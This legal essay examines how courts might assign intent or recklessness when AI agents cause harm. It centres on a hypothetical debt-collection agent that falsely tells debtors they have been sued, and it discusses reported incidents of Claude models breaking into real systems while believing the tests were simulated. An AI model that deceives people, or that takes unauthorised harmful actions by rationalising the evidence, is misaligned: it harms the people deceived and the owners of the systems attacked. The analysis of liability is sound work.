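Suppose a firm collects overdue credit card debts for banks and keeps 20% of what it recovers. It wants to replace its callers with an AI agent built on a model it rents from a developer. In a pilot of 2,000 calls, the agent lied in 120, or 6%. Usually it said the bank had already sued the debtor, although the file it was reading from showed no lawsuit. An engineer then made the agent check each claim against the file before speaking. In another 2,000 calls it lied in 20, or 1%, but debtors paid less.

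| At 100,000 calls a month | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a lie | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Average recovered per call | $50 | $47 |
| Total recovered | $5 million | $4.7 million |
| The firm's share | $1 million | $940,000 |

The chief executive read both results, launched the agent without the fix and canceled two further tests. A debtor who paid because of an imaginary lawsuit now sues the firm for fraud, and a prosecutor is considering charges. Experiments on the agent can show why it lies, but not why the executive let it. (She made every decision herself, so nobody has to add together what different employees knew.)

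### Where the money came from

The executive says that she never wanted the agent to lie and rejected the fix only because it cost too much. The court needs to know why the fix cost money. Asking what she would have done if it had been free doesn't help, because she would probably have accepted it, and that shows only that she cared about money.

The lies may have worked. If the fix only prevented lies, then preventing them in 5% of calls reduced the average recovery by $3, so each lie brought in an extra $60 on average. The pilot's records should then show an average of about $106 from calls with a lie and $46 from honest ones. Alternatively, checking the file may have caused pauses that led debtors to hang up. In that case, honest and dishonest calls in the pilot might both have averaged $50, and the fix would have reduced recoveries even where the agent had nothing to lie about. The comparison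 should use debts of similar size, because the agent may lie more to people who owe more.

If the pauses had caused the drop in recoveries, removing them would have brought recoveries back to $50, and the executive would have had no reason to refuse an honest agent. If the extra money had come from the lies, recoveries would have stayed at $47 and she would still have objected. Her plan depends on deceiving people only in the second case.

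Even then, she acted with purpose only if she understood that the lies brought in the money and kept them for that reason. An email containing the words "the lawsuit line is what gets them to pay" would be strong evidence, much like the programmer's testimony against Coscia. Her best rebuttal would be a request, made before the launch, for a faster version of the fix, because someone who wanted the lies would have little reason to ask for one.

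### A certainty about nobody in particular

Even if the pauses explain her decision, she may have known that the agent would lie. It lied in 120 of 2,000 calls, so its true rate of lying was very likely between 5% and 7%. At 6%, the chance of 100 calls without a lie is about 0.2%. She could be practically certain that the agent would lie to some debtors, but the chance that it would lie to the one now suing was only 6%.

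The result depends on which of these probabilities a court uses. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law suggests limiting this kind of intent to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small group. Without that limit, a company that builds enough skyscrapers would count as intending workers' deaths, because it knows some will die. The debt collector is less sympathetic, because it could have prevented most of the lies cheaply, but its 100,000 debtors are too large a group to meet the limit.

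Relying on the total has another problem. A firm that adopted the fix would still expect 1,000 lies a month, and would be as certain as the firm that refused it that some debtors would be lied to. If that certainty were enough for intent, the law would treat both firms alike.

The executive could rebut the claim that she knew by showing that she honestly believed the engineer had installed the fix before the launch. She could also dispute the count, since the person scoring the calls might have treated "the bank may sue you" as a lie. But an error in the exact rate would not be enough, because even a 1% rate guarantees some lies at this volume.

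### Twelve dollars a lie

Recklessness is easier to prove here. The executive knew about the risk, so the dispute would be over how serious it was and whether she had a good enough reason to take it. A debtor who believes the lie that a bank has sued him may skip his rent to pay the debt. Each month, the fix would have prevented 5,000 lies and cost the firm $60,000 of its share, or $12 per lie. If that $60,000 came from lying, it shouldn't count as a justification at all.

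She might have had a better reason. The fix may also have made the agent wrongly tell some people that they owed nothing, so that they missed a real deadline. Or she may have arranged for an employee to phone everyone who agreed to pay and correct any false statements before taking the money. That safeguard would be good evidence that she had not disregarded the risk, if she chose it before the complaints arrived. If she never read the results, she might have been only negligent, unless she deliberately avoided reading them.

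For a civil fraud claim, recklessness about the truth is often enough. A prosecutor may have to prove more.

### The canceled tests

Canceling the tests adds little to the case if the agent stayed the same, because the executive already knew how often it lied. The cancellation becomes important if she can claim that the agent had changed. Suppose the developer replaced the model a week before the launch, and she says she assumed the new one was honest. Even if it still lied in 6% of calls, she may not have known.

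Under *Global-Tech*, the debtor would have to prove that she believed the new model probably still lied and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The pilot gave her a reason to suspect it, though a credible promise from the developer would weaken the inference. Canceling a test is a deliberate step, but firms cancel tests for many reasons. Cost would be a poor explanation if this firm had always retested after an update and skipped only this test, saving $4,000 on a product worth $1 million a month, but a good one if she had canceled every test at the firm during a cash shortage. Her position would be even stronger if she had replaced the tests with a weekly review of live calls, because people avoiding a fact don't usually arrange another way to learn it.

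The pilot also helps show what a willfully blind person would have done with the truth, which is normally a matter of speculation. The executive launched the agent after learning from the pilot that it lied in 6% of calls, which is good evidence that a second result would not have stopped her. Under Luban's approach to contrived ignorance, she would then be as culpable as if she had known.

### Texas and California

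In Texas, some AI cases depend on intent. *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on one group, "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate this intent.

The relevant chapter does not ban lying to debtors in general. But suppose a quarter of the people called in the pilot were Black, and the agent lied in 9% of calls to them and 5% of calls to everyone else. The gap would not prove a violation "by itself," but that wording lets the state combine it with other evidence, such as a memo showing that the executive noticed the gap and rejected a cheap way to close it. Since the chapter does not define intent, a court would have to decide whether intent means acting because of the gap or merely knowing about it. *Feeney* suggests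 the first, at least for constitutional discrimination claims.

Other parts of the Texas law are narrower still, banning systems developed with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights or producing certain illegal sexual images. Read literally, this would excuse a developer who had that aim and also wanted to make money. The discrimination clause doesn't contain the word "sole", so a second motive is no defense to it.

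Only the state attorney general can sue under the chapter, and only after giving the firm 60 days to correct the violation. The penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is between $80,000 and $200,000. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a firm uses to evaluate its system and a list of the system's known limitations. Such a demand could uncover the debt collector's pilot.

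California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted through AB 316, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The provision doesn't address the defendant's mental state. In a statement on the bill's signing, the office of its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, described it as ensuring accountability when AI causes harm.

The debt collector therefore could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent had decided to lie on its own. But the provision still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the developer had changed the model without warning, the firm could blame the developer. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the lies, which is close to the forbidden defense. The pilot would defeat that argument, but it might work for a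 firm that had never run one. The California rule also doesn't prove intent, so a claimant alleging deliberate fraud must still show what the people at the firm knew or wanted.

### What a supplier knows about its customers

The developer of the debt collector's model may know that some of its customers allow their agents to lie. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned similar knowledge. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to illegal copying. Cox warned subscribers and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while terminating hundreds of thousands in the same period for not paying their bills.

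Sony's comparison resembles the comparators used in discrimination cases, because it shows that Cox was willing to cut subscribers off when it cared about the reason. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury found Cox liable for its subscribers' copying and awarded $1 billion.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe and doing too little to stop them is not enough, so Sony's comparison was irrelevant.

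Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought courts should be able to infer intent from knowledge. In her example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, could have intended to aid the shooting even without wanting it to happen. But the knowledge must be specific. In a 2025 case, the Court had little doubt that gun manufacturers knew some dealers' sales were unlawful, yet it held that this did not show an intent to help the dealers. Sotomayor thought the facts about Cox also ruled out the inference, because an internet provider can't tell which person in a household or coffee shop is using a connection.

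*Cox* is a copyright decision about helping others break the law, so it would not protect the debt collector, whose own agent made the calls. The developer could borrow the decision's reasoning, since it sells a general-purpose model that most customers use lawfully. That argument would fail if the developer had advertised an agent that "says whatever gets people to pay". On Sotomayor's approach, the developer could also be liable if the debt collector had reported the 6% rate and the developer had helped it keep the lies.

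Sotomayor's approach makes better use of the evidence. Thomas's rule is simpler, and it protects companies that cannot see what their customers are doing, but it ignores how a supplier responds to warnings. Sotomayor pointed out that under Thomas's rule, a provider would not be liable even for connecting a customer who said that a competing provider had cut him off for piracy. An AI developer that stores its customers' conversations may be able to see much more than Cox could.

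### Florida's case against OpenAI

What the developer knew is central to Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the company in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in a deadly shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. On June 1 he also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in civil court. The state claims that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and that it suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026).

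Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts in the suit: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation, and one for public nuisance. What OpenAI knew matters most to the misrepresentation count, because the state can win on negligence without proving that anyone lied. General awareness that chatbots can be dangerous would be weak evidence of fraud, but an internal warning about a specific danger, followed by a public denial that the danger existed, would be much stronger.

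A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then requested a temporary injunction, and his motion cites several incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI answered that it was committed to working with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The incidents are more useful for an injunction, which concerns future danger, than for proving what OpenAI knew when it released ChatGPT, because later events alone cannot show earlier knowledge.

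Uthmeier has also proposed legislation to punish corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Such a law would have to specify whose mental state counts, if anyone's.

An earlier Florida case settled before a jury could decide what the defendants had known. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence and product liability, but dismissed the claim that Character Technologies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The judge also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The free-speech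 question is also in dispute in a separate federal suit over the university shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### What an earlier warning proves

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's assessment identifies two faults in the models' behavior, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue) and recklessness (a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task).

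Anthropic tested this by changing the information available to the models. When investigators gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, it admitted more readily that it might cause real harm, but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorized the attack. In July, Anthropic had said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

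A claimant cannot prove that a developer was reckless just by showing that its model was. A claim against Anthropic would need evidence about people at the company, and the claimant might start with its system cards. Anthropic acknowledges that these had already described milder forms of both faults. In one business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 produced a rationale for engaging in price-fixing, which it had earlier labeled unethical.

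The system cards prove that Anthropic knew its models sometimes behaved this way. They don't prove that it expected anything so serious, and the company reports that its checks before release gave no such warning. The harm also depended on a supposedly isolated test being online. Recklessness requires consciously disregarding a risk, and someone who believed the test was isolated would not have been doing that. On this evidence, a claim that Anthropic or the outside partner that built the tests was negligent in failing to check the connection would be more plausible than a claim of recklessness. Recklessness would become the more plausible claim if there were evidence of an ignored email about the open connection.

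The debt collector had much more specific notice, because its pilot revealed the same lie that later deceived the debtor. If the pilot had shown only that the agent exaggerated deadlines, the executive would have known that it was sometimes dishonest, but might not have expected it to invent lawsuits. The more an earlier incident resembles the later one in kind and severity, the more it proves about what the company knew.

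Anthropic now has much better notice of the risk. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved in similar ways in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict real behavior, but it could hardly claim to be surprised by another such incident. Its response is also evidence of its attitude. It has added tests for these faults, strengthened the isolation of its testing environments and brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

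That autumn, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. To impose criminal liability, Congress would have to decide how much warning makes a company reckless. If knowing about any milder misconduct were enough, almost every developer that publishes honest safety reports would be reckless, but requiring an identical earlier intrusion would remove the criminal risk for each company's first one.

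### The firm that never tests

The pilot is the best evidence against the debt collector. If the firm had never run it, the executive could truthfully have said she didn't know the agent lied. A cautious lawyer might advise the next firm not to test. Fear of creating evidence could also discourage a company from looking for past incidents. Anthropic had already announced three intrusions when it found the fourth while preparing records for METR, and it then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might have stopped looking after the first three.

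This objection is serious, but the test result is only part of the evidence. The pilot is so damaging to the executive because she ignored it. If she had installed the fix, the pilot would have been her best proof that she took the risk seriously.

Willful blindness covers a firm that cancels a test because it expects a bad result, but not one that has never tested anything and never wondered whether its agent lies. The law needs a duty to test to reach the second firm. A court can find that firm negligent if a reasonable collector would have run a pilot, and a legislature can require one. The penalty must be large enough that firms don't save money by not testing, as they would if failing to test cost $50,000 and a proven fraud cost $5 million.

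Lawmakers can also protect firms that test their systems. Under the Texas Legislature's act, a defendant may not be found liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This means firms aren't penalized for what their tests find, but it seems too generous because the clause does not expressly require them to fix it. A firm could discover an intentional violation, leave it in place and claim protection.

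The copyright safe harbor in *Cox* is better designed in this respect, because it protects internet providers only if they reasonably implement a policy for terminating repeat infringers. But a safe harbor is useful to providers only if they would otherwise be liable. Sotomayor objected that the majority had removed nearly all of that liability, leaving Cox free to abandon its warnings. A sensible rule for AI would protect a firm's test results for a limited time while it corrects the problem they reveal, and let claimants use them if it does nothing.

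### Liability without intent

Many claims against AI companies don't require proof of intent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of AB 316, cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A common way to assess care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under that test, the debt collector should have installed the fix if the average lie did more than $12 of harm, whatever the executive wanted or believed.

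Negligence has two drawbacks here. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the debtor lost mainly money. The court also has to decide what a reasonable firm would have done, which is difficult when the technology is new and few firms have published their error rates.

Strict liability avoids the second problem by making the firm pay for the harm its agent's lies cause, however careful it was. It also answers the objection about testing. Ignorance no longer reduces what the firm owes, and a test may save it money by helping it prevent lies. The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act already comes close to strict liability. It forbids collectors to make false statements about a debt, generally without requiring proof of intent. A collector can escape liability by proving that the violation was an unintentional error made despite procedures reasonably designed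 to prevent it. A firm that had rejected such a procedure would struggle to use this defense.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products. If human callers lied in 8% of calls, even the unfixed agent would be an improvement, and the law shouldn't make it more expensive to use than human callers. But employers are generally liable for their employees' lies too, so applying the same rule to both would favor whichever lied less. The objection is stronger for the developer of a general-purpose model, which might have to pay for mistakes by thousands of customers it can't supervise.

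Strict liability also fails to deter if few victims sue. Suppose a lie does $200 of harm on average, but only one debtor in 50 brings a claim. The firm would then expect to pay $4 per lie, so it would still save money by refusing the $12 fix. The federal act allows a court to award an individual up to $1,000 beyond actual losses, which could raise the expected cost to $24. Punitive damages could raise it further, but a court would normally need evidence of something worse than carelessness, such as the executive's decision to launch an agent that she knew would lie.
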